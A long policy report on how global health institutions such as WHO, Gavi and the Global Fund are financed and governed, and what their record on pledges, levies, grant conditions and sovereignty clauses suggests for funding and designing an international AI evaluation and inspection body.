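The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). That is about $130 million a year, less than half what the United States alone used to give Gavi. Most of it came from France. Some of Unitaid's other supporters, including Britain, contribute from their ordinary budgets.

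A levy brings in money without a new pledge each year, but a parliament can still change the rate or keep the proceeds. In 2025, France raised its airline ticket tax sharply to help its own budget, and Unitaid had no claim to the extra revenue.

### Which promises are hardest to break

| Source of income | Record so far | How a government can stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | WHO collected about 70% for 2025 | Default or leave |
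| Replenishment pledges | Donors paid about 76% of the Global Fund's seventh round | Withhold an instalment |
| IFFIm pledges | No known default, one long delay | Break a contract |
| Purchase commitment | Paid as manufacturers supplied vaccines | Break a contract |
| Airline levy | More than $2.5 billion, mostly from France | Change its tax law |

Binding pledges have the best record, and they would have helped Gavi in its dispute over vaccine safety. If the United States had promised its $600 million through IFFIm, Gavi could have borrowed against the money and spent it before the dispute began. The administration could still have refused to pay, but it would have had to break a contract, with consequences for investors.

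Donors to IFFIm keep some influence. They set limits on its early spending, and Gavi needed their approval to reuse $480 million left over from its COVID-19 work. They also decide whether to make new pledges as the old ones run out. A levy leaves fewer opportunities for pressure, but if one country supplies most of the proceeds, its finance ministry can do as much damage as a large donor.

### Bonds and purchase promises for AI

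In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General suggested "AI development bonds" modelled on IFFIm. The proceeds could go to a proposed Global Fund for AI, which would need $1 billion to $3 billion to start. Under IFFIm's borrowing limit and at a 4% interest rate, raising $1 billion for immediate use would take binding pledges of about $97 million a year for 20 years, and raising $3 billion would take about $290 million a year.

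The United Nations considers such bonds especially suitable for data centres, which cost a lot to build and provide benefits for years. That reasoning holds for buildings, power supplies and cables, but much less for chips, because donors could still be paying for them long after the fund had replaced them. If computing power halves in price every 18 months, as assumed earlier, the fund would also be paying interest to buy chips at a higher price than if it waited. Shorter pledges would suit chips better but would raise less. A pledge of $100 million a year for five years has a present value of $445 million, of which about $340 million would be available at once.

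An evaluation and inspection body would gain little from borrowing because most of its costs would be salaries, which recur every year. It could still ask governments for binding ten-year pledges and spend each payment as it arrives. This would give it much of IFFIm's predictability without the interest, but with no bondholders to repay, governments would have one less reason not to default. Borrowing could pay for one-off costs such as a secure laboratory. Pearson and colleagues also thought IFFIm's model suited one-off costs or mature organisations better than expanding organisations.

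A capacity fund could also use purchase commitments, such as a promise to pay a fixed amount for speech recognition that reaches a stated accuracy in languages that companies neglect. Setting the price would be difficult, because a general-purpose model might reach the standard before the fund had paid anyone to work on it. A short, fixed-term commitment would limit that risk.

### Levies on AI companies

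The Secretary-General also proposed that large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions" to the Global Fund for AI. Raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. The proposal cites the airline levy as inspiration, but the platforms' payments would be voluntary and therefore no more secure than other gifts.

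A compulsory levy could be more durable. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue companies earn from the use of their models. He had in mind redistribution by governments, not funding for an international institution, which would need far less. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan et al., 2026) cites a forecast that the AI market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. A levy on that whole market would raise the following amounts.

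| Rate | Yearly income in 2033 | Income if the market is a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $480 million | $48 million |
| 0.05% | $2.4 billion | $240 million |
| 3% | $144 billion | $14.4 billion |

A 0.01% levy would raise almost $500 million, Curl's highest estimate for standards enforcement. If the market were a tenth as large, the levy would raise just under $50 million, his lowest estimate. The forecast also covers a broad market, and governments might be able to tax only part of it.

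No international body could impose this levy itself. A charge on companies' worldwide revenue would need laws in the countries where they are based, above all the United States and China. But a group of willing countries could tax AI services sold to their own residents, much as France taxes passengers who leave from its airports, whichever airline they use. They would have to expect retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

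A levy on chips would be easy to collect because so few companies make them, but the countries where those companies operate would have to agree. Importing countries could charge it at the border instead, though governments trying to attract data centres would be reluctant to. A levy on computing power could push data centres into countries that do not charge it. Taxing sales avoids much of this problem because companies can move their computers to another country more easily than their customers.

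In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed another approach, the windfall clause. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if these became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. The promise costs a company little when it signs, which makes agreement easier. But the clause would provide no money to pay inspectors until profits reached that level.

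### Endowments

An endowment reverses IFFIm's approach, since donors provide the money early and the institution spends only the investment returns. Once donors have paid, they can no longer threaten to withhold the money, but they can still influence the institution through its founding rules and trustees.

This independence is expensive because an endowment that can spend 4% a year must be 25 times the annual budget. Funding standards enforcement within Curl's range would require an endowment of $1.25 billion to $12.5 billion, whereas the lowest estimate for a scientific panel, $5 million a year, would require $125 million.

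Current AI, a partnership that funds public AI tools and data, had initial commitments of $400 million, which Velasco and colleagues describe as an endowment. If Current AI invested all of it and spent 4% a year, its annual budget would be $16 million, enough for a modest scientific panel but not for an inspection body. An evaluator's endowment should avoid shares in AI companies, because a critical report could reduce the evaluator's income.

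### Would audit fees make an evaluator dependent?

Companies could probably afford more than the $200,000 audit fee that Curl proposes. He notes that publicly traded companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. If all 45 AI companies paid that much, the evaluator would receive $99 million a year instead of about $10 million.

Even if no single company could withhold its fee, the evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole. If it earned a fee for every model it tested, it would lose income whenever a ban or a strict rule led companies to release fewer models. With a flat fee of $200,000 per company, its income would fall from $9 million to $1 million if mergers reduced the number of companies from 45 to five.

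American drug regulation shows how an industry can gain influence through compulsory fees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and fees now cover well over half of its spending on human drugs. Every five years, the FDA negotiates terms with the industry, including review deadlines, and Congress must then renew the arrangement. The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster, which patients also wanted. But in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

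An AI evaluator could avoid some of this pressure if governments set its budget for several years and collected the fees themselves. They would pay the evaluator the same amount however many models it tested or rejected, and cover any shortfall from dues. Companies could comment on the fees but would not negotiate deadlines or test standards. Governments would also have to require the audits by law. The United States and China could impose this requirement on companies based there, and other countries could make an audit a condition of selling a model in their markets.

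## Country ownership and the conditions attached to grants

Country ownership is the principle that the country receiving a grant decides what the money is for and runs the programme. It covers who sets the priorities, who holds the money, who audits the spending, and who pays when the grant ends. Funders often hand over some of these responsibilities and keep the rest.

| | Global Fund | Gavi | US agreements of 2025–26 |
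|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | A national committee, subject to expert review | The government, from the vaccines Gavi supports | The government and the US State Department, by negotiation |
| Who holds the money | A ministry, charity or UN agency | Mostly UNICEF, which buys the vaccines | American contractors at first, then increasingly the government |
| Who audits | The Fund's inspector general and local firms | Gavi's own auditors | The United States |
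| Who pays afterwards | The government, often with no fixed date | The government, after its share has risen to 100% | The government, with most agreements ending in 2030 |

### How the Global Fund shares control

A Global Fund grant begins with a country coordinating mechanism, a national committee of officials, charities, donors and people affected by the diseases. The committee writes the application, nominates an organisation to manage the money and oversees its work. The Fund insists on members from outside government partly because HIV is common among drug users, sex workers and gay men, whom many governments treat as criminals.

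Independent experts review the application and can send it back for changes. The Fund then pays in instalments, after a firm it hires in the country checks the results and the accounts. An inspector general, who reports to the Fund's board rather than its managers, investigates fraud and publishes the findings.

The committees have often been weak overseers. When the inspector general audited 50 of them in 2016, more than half had failed to seek the views of people outside the committee, including people with the diseases. The Fund later paid for more staff and training, starting with 18 committees.

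Linking payment to performance has also proved difficult. In 2013, Victoria Fan and colleagues analysed 508 Global Fund grants from 2003 to 2012. Grants with better early ratings were more likely to receive some money in their second phase, but the ratings had no clear relation to the amount. Outsiders could not reproduce the ratings because they depended partly on the staff's judgement.

Gavi once paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared those reports with household surveys. Governments had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested 7.4 million. Gavi owed about $150 million based on the surveys, roughly half the $290 million it had calculated from the reports.

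A donor's targets can also displace local plans. Congress once required PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, to spend a third of its prevention money on promoting faithfulness and abstinence until marriage. In 2006, congressional auditors found that 17 of the 20 country teams subject to the rule had trouble fitting it to local conditions. Some cut programmes that prevented mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Congress dropped the fixed share in 2008.

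### When auditors find theft

In 2008, Zimbabwe's central bank used $7.3 million from a Global Fund grant. It repaid the money after the Fund protested. The Fund then had the UN Development Programme manage its grants in Zimbabwe, which kept its health programmes but no longer controlled the money.

The Fund reacted more severely in Mali in 2010. After its inspector general found that officials had stolen about $4 million, the Fund suspended two malaria grants and ended a tuberculosis grant. The inspector general published these findings along with others, and in January 2011 the Associated Press reported them as evidence of widespread corruption. Germany and Sweden withheld contributions, although the Fund was then seeking the return of only $34 million of the $13 billion it had paid out. An institution that publishes its auditor's findings can therefore lose far more money than was stolen,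 at least at first.

Governments sometimes act only when a donor does. In 2025, the United States withdrew $50 million a year from Zambia's health sector over "systemic theft" of donated medicines. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that Zambia dismissed all 150 workers at its medical supplies agency shortly before signing a new agreement with the United States in October 2026.

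### Gavi's co-financing and the end of support

Gavi raises a country's contribution as its income grows. Under the policy in force before 2026, the poorest countries paid $0.20 a dose for most vaccines. Once a country passed the World Bank's low-income threshold, its payment rose by 15% a year. When its average income passed a second threshold, roughly $1,800 per person in 2025, its share rose in equal steps over eight years until it paid the full price.

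If a vaccine costs $3 a dose and a country starts by paying $0.20 of that, five years of 15% increases would raise its payment to about $0.40. The payment would then rise by about $0.33 a year for eight years. The steepest increases therefore come in the last eight years, and a country that stays in arrears can lose Gavi's support.

Sri Lanka and Bhutan kept vaccinating more than 90% of their infants after Gavi's support ended. Angola, whose support ended in 2018, gave the standard three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to fewer than half of its infants in 2021 and 2022, according to WHO and UNICEF estimates at the time. Angola's coverage had been poor before Gavi left, and the pandemic and low oil revenue made it worse, so the end of support was only one possible cause. But Angola's case shows that national income is a poor guide to whether a health system is ready for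 support to end. Gavi later offered new help to Angola, the Republic of Congo and Timor-Leste.

Services for unpopular groups are especially likely to lose funding when a donor leaves. The Global Fund stopped paying for HIV work in Romania in 2010, and the government replaced little of the support for drug users. Drug users' share of new HIV cases rose from about 3% in 2010 to about 30% in 2013, although a shift to drugs that people inject more often also contributed.

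Withdrawing slowly also has a drawback, because the longer a fund stays, the less reason a finance ministry has to take over the bill. The Global Fund, for example, does not expect to leave South Africa until well into the 2030s, according to the Center for Global Development's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*.

### The Lusaka Agenda and health sovereignty

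In December 2023, governments and the large health funds agreed on the Lusaka Agenda, a non-binding statement that calls on funds to follow countries' priorities, support general health services and prepare for governments to take over the funding. The African Union endorsed it. In August 2025, after the American aid cuts, Ghana's president, John Mahama, hosted a summit in Accra on African "health sovereignty", where participants made similar demands.

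CGD's post supports this with a thought experiment about a clinic in a poor country. With $1,000, a clinic that chose the four most cost-effective treatments across all diseases would prevent the loss of 117 years of healthy life. If the clinic could fund only HIV treatments, the four most cost-effective would prevent the loss of 52. The calculation assumes that the clinic can identify the best treatments and that its government will let it provide them. The author manages a programme that helps governments set health priorities, and discloses this interest.

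African governments want more control over health programs but have been slow to fund them. In 2001, they promised to spend 15% of their budgets on health. By 2024, the average was about 7%, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*.

### The US bilateral agreements

In September 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would replace much of its health aid with agreements negotiated with individual governments. Most run from 2026 to 2030 and require the recipient government to spend more as the United States spends less. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes "long-term country ownership" as their central aim.

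By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed agreements. Think Global Health values 35 of these at $26.7 billion or more, with recipient governments paying about 40%. Nigeria's share is 59% and Botswana's is 78%. KFF warns that the totals are hard to interpret because some governments may be counting money they already spend.

Under the agreements, US funding falls faster than recipient governments' spending rises. On average, the countries that had signed by mid-2026 will receive 58% less from the United States than in 2024, according to CGD's *Where the Trump Administration's Global Health Agreements Stand*. Think Global Health found that in 11 countries, combined spending by the United States and the recipient government under the agreements would fall by an average of nearly 19% by 2030, even if both kept their promises.

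A country must meet every target each year to receive full payment. CGD notes that a fall in the currency or in export prices could make a government miss its spending target, and the United States would then cut its funding too. Every published agreement sets penalties for a recipient government that pays too little, but only Nigeria's has a clause that might apply if the United States underpays.

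These terms also affect priorities. Think Global Health found that South Sudan's draft agreement mentioned measles four times and never mentioned malaria, although malaria caused 5.4% of premature deaths there in 2023 and measles caused 0.4%. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, compared nine agreements and found that their penalties and data terms often differed for no clear reason.

The most disputed clauses cover data and biological samples. At least nine African governments have agreed to send them to the United States within five days of a request, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Imray and Zimba, 2026). The United States may pass them to up to ten unnamed American organisations to develop tests and treatments. The country that supplied them would have to pay for any resulting treatment and wait until American needs had been met. WHO's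 Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, aims to give countries something in return for their samples.

The United States has an interest in this information because early samples help scientists track an outbreak and design vaccines. But the US government made unrelated treatment conditional on countries sharing the information. JURIST's *HRW*, which summarises a Human Rights Watch analysis, reports that a government's funding can change if it does not share what it promised and fails to correct this. Uganda signed the agreement, and Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, described the choice as one between exploitation and death (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026, *Digital Colonialism*).

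### What happened when countries resisted

Kenya signed the first of the US health agreements on 4 December 2025, for $1.6 billion in American funding. Within weeks, one High Court judge suspended the transfer of health data and another suspended the whole agreement, as JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* describes. The Court of Appeal lifted the second suspension in May 2026. Its judges explained in October that patients who depended on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria might die, according to *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (allAfrica, 2026).

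On 8 December 2026, High Court judge Patricia Nyaundi declared the health agreement and a related data agreement void because the government had signed them without proper public participation. She also refused to delay the ruling for 30 days, according to KELIN (2026), a Kenyan legal rights group. Xinhua (2026) reported that one petitioner, a consumer federation, had argued that Kenyan courts could not recall or restrict data once it was abroad. Kenya's government had wanted the agreement, so the dispute was within Kenya, over who may commit the country.

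Zambia negotiated for ten months and won better terms. PEPFAR had paid for 84% of Zambia's HIV programme in 2024, which left the government highly vulnerable to American pressure. Cullinan (2026), in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*, describes a leaked State Department memo that proposed publicly withdrawing support "on a massive scale" to secure American priorities, including access to minerals. Under the agreement signed in October 2026, the United States will provide $1.52 billion and Zambia will provide $975 million. The agreement has no clauses on patient data or samples, and the two governments are negotiating over minerals separately.

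Ghana rejected a US offer of about $109 million in health funding over five years. President Mahama objected to handing over medical records and information on pathogens, and to limits on Ghana's drug regulator, according to The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Beyond "Humiliating"* (2026). *Gov’t reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection* (2026) reports that Ghana was still reviewing a revised US proposal in October.

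Zimbabwe also rejected a memorandum of understanding with the United States, partly over data and samples, and lost all its American health programmes at the end of September 2026. The American ambassador said the United States respected Zimbabwe's "sovereign decision", according to The Zimbabwean's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026). Zimbabwe has a special tax for HIV treatment but cannot easily replace the American money. *Health Crisis Looms For Zimbabwe Following US Withdrawal Of Aid* (Moyo, 2026) cites a projection of more than 75,000 new HIV infections within a year if PEPFAR left and nobody filled the gap.

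The different outcomes probably owe more to bargaining power than to the strength of each country's objections. A formal right to refuse a grant is of little use to a government that cannot do without the money. Zambia has copper that the United States wants, and Ghana risked only about $22 million a year, compared with Zambia's $300 million. Zimbabwe had neither advantage.

### The case for conditions and the case against

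Donors need some conditions, because their own taxpayers will not keep paying for medicines that officials steal. Conditions can also protect people whom their governments would neglect. If the Global Fund gave all its money to health ministries without conditions, some ministries would spend nothing on the groups most likely to catch HIV. Think Global Health expects governments to dominate most of the new American programmes, leaving less room for local charities.

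The objection is strongest against conditions that serve the donor at the recipient's expense or have nothing to do with the grant. Unlike an audit of medicine stocks, access to copper mines does not help patients. Mike Reid, PEPFAR's chief science officer, resigned over the treatment of Zambia because he thought health aid should not depend on unrelated commercial aims.

Even useful conditions may last only as long as the grant. A ministry that collects data only for a donor can stop when the payments end. The Global Fund's committees at least leave behind people who know how to question a budget, but the committees' influence also depends on having a grant to oversee.

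### Terms for AI grants and shared computing

Velasco and colleagues drew partly on the Global Fund and Gavi to design a process for AI capacity funds. A country would write its own plan for data, algorithms and computing, and independent experts would review it. The fund would usually pay for 12 months and then release more money according to results. No contributor would hold more than 20% of the votes, and the fund would carry out random audits. Velasco and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this design for AI.

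A government may want computing power for crop forecasts or for monitoring its critics, so a national committee that includes researchers, charities and the public should choose the projects, as with the Global Fund's grants. The AI fund's experts could reject an unsafe or unworkable project, but should not replace it with one they prefer. The fund should also measure results independently, because governments could inflate the number of people trained or hours of computing used as easily as they inflated vaccination figures.

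When a donor stops sending medicines, clinics can use their remaining stock, but a computing provider can close an account in minutes, and a hospital that relies on it may have no substitute. The fund should be able to suspend a project immediately if someone steals a model or uses the computers for a cyberattack, but other projects in the country should continue. For missed payments or poor results, it could give six to twelve months' notice and allow an appeal to a panel that donors do not control. These rules would bind only the fund, so a government that controls chip exports or a company that owns the data centre could still stop the service unless it had signed the same terms.

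The fund could fairly require secure storage of powerful models, records of large training runs, reports of serious incidents and a ban on developing weapons, because these conditions concern the harm that the computing power itself could do. A useful test of fairness is whether the fund would impose the same condition on a laboratory in a donor country. Security rules would pass, but a requirement to buy the donor's chips or hand over unrelated data would not. Some fair conditions would still be expensive for a small university to meet, so the fund should pay for them.

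In AI, medical records and recordings of a local language raise much the same issue as the samples covered by the American clauses. A country could supply this data, and a foreign company could train a model on it and sell the model back. The Kenyan petitioners' worry about recalling data applies even more strongly here, because it is very difficult to remove what a model has learned from particular records. The grant should let the country keep its data, limit what others may use it for, and guarantee the country access to any model trained on it.

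Owning a model may be of little use to a country if the model runs only on the provider's computers. Researchers who adapt a company's closed model to a local language lose their version when the company ends their access. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, may be less capable, but the country can move it to another computer when the grant ends.

A capacity fund could copy Gavi's gradual co-financing, and falling prices would make the final steps easier. Suppose a country pays 10% of a $10 million yearly bill for computing power. If the price halves every 18 months, as assumed earlier, the same amount will cost about $1 million after five years, so the country could pay the whole bill without increasing its contribution. But staff and electricity would not become cheaper at that rate, and researchers would probably want much more computing power by then. The fund and the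 country should agree at the start on the level of service the country will eventually pay for.

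## Treaty clauses that protect state sovereignty

Zambia, Ghana and Zimbabwe argued over the terms of US health funding in separate negotiations. A treaty settles many such arguments in advance with a sovereignty clause, which leaves a decision to the state rather than the international body. Under a no-command clause, the body's staff cannot direct national policy. Under a consent clause, they can enter a country or see its data only if the government agrees. An opt-out clause lets a state reject a new obligation or leave the treaty.

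These clauses determine which refusals legally count as a breach. If a treaty obliges a state to admit inspectors, a government that turns them away has broken the treaty, and other members can demand a remedy. If the treaty instead requires the state's consent to inspections, the government can lawfully refuse.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, on 20 May 2025 after three years of talks. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States did not take part in the final negotiations.

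Under Article 22 of the text in WHO (2025), neither the secretariat nor the director-general has any authority "to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The article specifically rules out WHO imposing travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns. WHO had no power to impose these before, so the clause changed little in law, but ministers could quote it to worried voters.

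The treaty also has weak enforcement provisions. A future mechanism will review parties' progress, but it must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive", and its recommendations will not be binding. A dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. A party can give notice of withdrawal after two years and leave a year later, so joining commits a state for at least three years.

Article 18, on financing, sets no amount or scale for payments. Each party must maintain or increase its own spending on pandemics "as necessary" and help raise money for poorer countries, but only as far as its law and available resources allow. A Coordinating Financial Mechanism will study what countries need, list the money available and help them apply for it. The mechanism has no income of its own to distribute and will seek voluntary contributions, including from industries that benefit from pandemic preparedness.

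The parties must also adopt their budget by consensus, which lets any one of them block it. WHO itself can put its budget to a vote. If WHO had needed consensus in 2025, China could have blocked the 20% rise in dues by holding to its early objections.

### The unfinished annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until member states finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Countries would provide samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies would provide products in return. In a pandemic emergency, each company would aim to offer WHO 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them, with at least half of that share free. Companies would sign binding contracts with WHO, so their duties would be firmer than most of those the agreement places on states.

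Members missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival proposals, one from the African group and one from the European Union. They differ over who holds the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Members also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer.

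The African proposal has the stronger consent clause. Samples and data would always stay with countries or regional centres (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). To use them, a manufacturer would need an agreement with the country or centre and a separate benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) doubts that control over pathogens gives countries much bargaining power, because a company can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere. Love would instead impose the duty to share when a company asks a government to approve or buy its product. Cullinan reports that Pakistan's delegate answered this kind of argument at the November talks, saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful, timely and traceable access to it. The delegate added that countries would share more readily if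 they could see what they got in return. That may be true, but it concerns trust between governments, whereas Love's proposal would work even on a company that never signed up to the system.

Members secured a success in 2025 by adopting the Pandemic Agreement and leaving its hardest bargain to an annex, but they still have no working system. In November 2026, they were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

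### The amended International Health Regulations

Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every WHO member that does not object in time, whereas a treaty like the Pandemic Agreement binds only the states that ratify it. In June 2024, WHO's members agreed amendments that created a new level of alert called a pandemic emergency, the financing mechanism that the Pandemic Agreement will share, and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect two months later for those that did not, as South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, explains.

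The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, and a few other countries, including Italy, rejected them too. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. That claim was wrong, because the Regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. Tedros replied that WHO could not mandate lockdowns, according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. In a joint statement that HHS published the same day, the US health secretary and secretary of state also complained that vague wording would give WHO too much influence over national decisions. This complaint was more reasonable, because advice can put political pressure on a government that is legally free to ignore it.

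The opt-out clause let the other members go ahead without the United States, and the amendments took effect about 15 months after adoption. The annex needs agreement among governments with opposed interests, and by late 2026 it was about six months overdue.

### What WHO could find out about the origin of COVID-19

When WHO asks a government about a suspected outbreak, the Regulations require the government to give an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO must offer to help assess the danger, but it has no right to enter the country. If the government declines the offer, WHO can share what it already knows with other states.

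The search for the origin of COVID-19 depended even more on consent. In May 2020, the World Health Assembly asked WHO to look for the animal source, and WHO spent months negotiating terms with China. A joint team of 17 international and 17 Chinese experts did the work. The international members reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the outbreak there. One of them, Dominic Dwyer, said the team had asked for patient-level data on 174 early cases and received only a summary.

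The team reported in March 2021 that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely. Tedros said the possibility needed more investigation, and in July he proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the plan, as it was entitled to do.

WHO then set up a permanent advisory group, SAGO, which reported in 2022 and again in June 2025. WHO says it had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. It says China had shared none of this. Health Policy Watch quotes the group's chair, Marietjie Venter, as saying that China had shared some of the requested information, including hundreds of sequences. The accounts conflict on the sequences, but both describe important gaps.

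Governments other than China also withheld evidence. Tedros said that WHO had asked them for their intelligence reports on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 and had received neither the reports nor the underlying data, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

The group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, either directly from bats or through another animal. Tedros still kept every explanation open, including a laboratory leak. China's refusal to share laboratory records hurt the investigation of a leak most, because investigators would need those records to rule one out. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that China's health commission dismissed the report and called its requests "groundless".

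Reviewers disagreed about whether WHO needed stronger powers. The Independent Panel, which judged WHO's emergency declaration late, wanted WHO to be able to send investigators without waiting for a country's approval, according to PBS. Medical Xpress (2021) noted that these "guaranteed rights of access" would require members to give up some powers. WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reports that a separate review committee blamed governments' failure to follow the Regulations more than the Regulations' design.

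The committee's argument fits the first weeks of the outbreak, when China already had a duty to share information. It fits the later search less well, because no rule required China to open its laboratories, so better compliance with existing rules would not have opened them. Under a treaty right of access, China could still have refused, but it would have broken the treaty by doing so and would have found it harder to call the requests groundless.

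Members did not give WHO this right in the amended Regulations or the Pandemic Agreement. The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024) reviewed what had happened to the Panel's recommendations and found "a dangerous lack of progress".

### Do sovereignty clauses keep states paying?

Defenders of sovereignty clauses argue that governments will join and fund an institution only if it cannot overrule them. WHO's history supports the claim about joining. The United States joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave, and paid dues for more than 70 years. Members adopted the Pandemic Agreement with no votes against it and approved the 20% rise in dues the same day. China refused to share evidence, stayed in WHO and became its largest payer of dues. China might have left if WHO had been able to force an inspection, though nobody can know.

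The American exit is strong evidence against the part about paying. The table compares American objections with the clauses that were on offer.

| American objection | Relevant clause | Did the clause answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| WHO could order lockdowns | The no-command clause and the right to reject amendments | Yes, in law |
| WHO's advice has too much influence on national policy | The same clauses | Partly, since advice still creates pressure |
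| The United States pays too much | None | No |
| WHO gives in to political influence, especially from China | None | No |
| WHO held back vital information during the pandemic | Consent clauses | No, because they limit what WHO can learn |

The order that began the withdrawal, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), does not list sovereignty among its reasons. It cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states and its "unfairly onerous" charges. It also states that China paid almost 90% less than the United States. That roughly matches the figures for 2018–19 if voluntary contributions are included, but the United States chose to make those. In dues alone, China owed about a third less than the United States in 2025.

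Drafts of the Pandemic Agreement already contained the no-command clause when President Trump signed the order, but he still ended American participation in the talks. The final American statement, which HHS published in January 2026, again focused on WHO's failures during the pandemic and the influence of hostile countries.

The United States therefore wanted WHO to have less power over it and more over China. These aims are partly compatible, because a treaty could give an institution the power to investigate without the power to give orders. WHO's members gave it neither power, and the same consent rules protect both American and Chinese laboratories.

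Trying to satisfy a reluctant member can also slow the other members down. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that some observers thought the absence of the United States had made the remaining delegations more constructive, though cuts to health funding had also made the talks more urgent.

Critics say that sovereignty clauses produce an institution with money but no power. The American exit helped to force a 21% cut in WHO's planned budget, but WHO does have some power. It declared an international emergency in January 2020 without needing China's permission, and it publicly listed the evidence that China had withheld. However, it could not settle a question when a government held the evidence and refused to share it, which would be a serious weakness in an organisation whose main job was inspection.

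### Which AI inspections need consent in advance

An AI evaluation and inspection body would face a harder version of WHO's problem. The United States and China would probably be both its largest funders and the main countries it inspected. Most of the evidence, such as models, training records and accident reports, would belong to companies rather than governments.

It would need different kinds of consent for different powers.

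| Power | Consent needed |
|---|---|
| Testing a model that anyone can use | None, though national law may have to override company terms that forbid such tests |
| Publishing results | None, though a government could ask for the removal of security secrets within a fixed time |
| Examining unreleased models and company records | The state's consent on joining, plus a national law that binds companies |
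| Visiting data centres | The same, with agreed limits on what inspectors may see |
| Ordering a company to stop training or withdraw a model | The government keeps this power |

The no-command clause in the last row would do little to limit the body's work, because an evaluator's job is to find out what a model can do, and governments could then decide how to respond. Drafters should make sure the clause covers only orders, so that nobody can use it to stop inspectors from publishing a result or naming a company.

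Governments should consent to access in advance, because they are least likely to agree when they have something to hide. A signature alone may not be enough, since Kenya's High Court voided a health agreement that the government had signed without proper public participation. An AI company could similarly challenge an inspection that its national law did not authorise. Each member should therefore pass the necessary law before its membership takes effect. Leaving the access rules to a later annex could delay the whole treaty, as it has delayed the Pandemic Agreement.

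The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for inspecting AI. A state that joins accepts that any other member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on its territory. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets, but only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection. No government demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI body should therefore let its own staff start inspections, so that no state has to accuse a rival.

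The African group's plan for pathogens suggests a way to protect company secrets. Inspectors could test a model on the company's own computers, so the model never left the building. But the company could end their access at any time. Inspectors would need to keep their own record of the results, and the treaty could require members to treat a blocked test as a failed one.

Love's argument also applies here. Countries without large AI companies could refuse to let a company sell its models to their residents until it admitted inspectors. They would not need consent from the United States or China. But a sales ban would put little pressure on a company over models it used only in its own laboratories, and the body would still depend on the company's home government for access to those.

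The AI body will also need rules for changing its tests as models change. Copying the opt-out clause in the International Health Regulations would let new tests take effect within months for every member that did not object. But a state should not be able to opt out of tests its own companies are likely to fail. The treaty could let a state object to a new category of inspection but not to technical updates within a category it has already accepted.

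### Keeping dues out of inspection disputes

China's behaviour at WHO shows that a government can refuse an inspection and keep paying its dues. But WHO had no right of access for China to violate, so refusing never put China's membership at risk. It is much less certain that China would keep paying an AI body that could accuse it of breaking a treaty.

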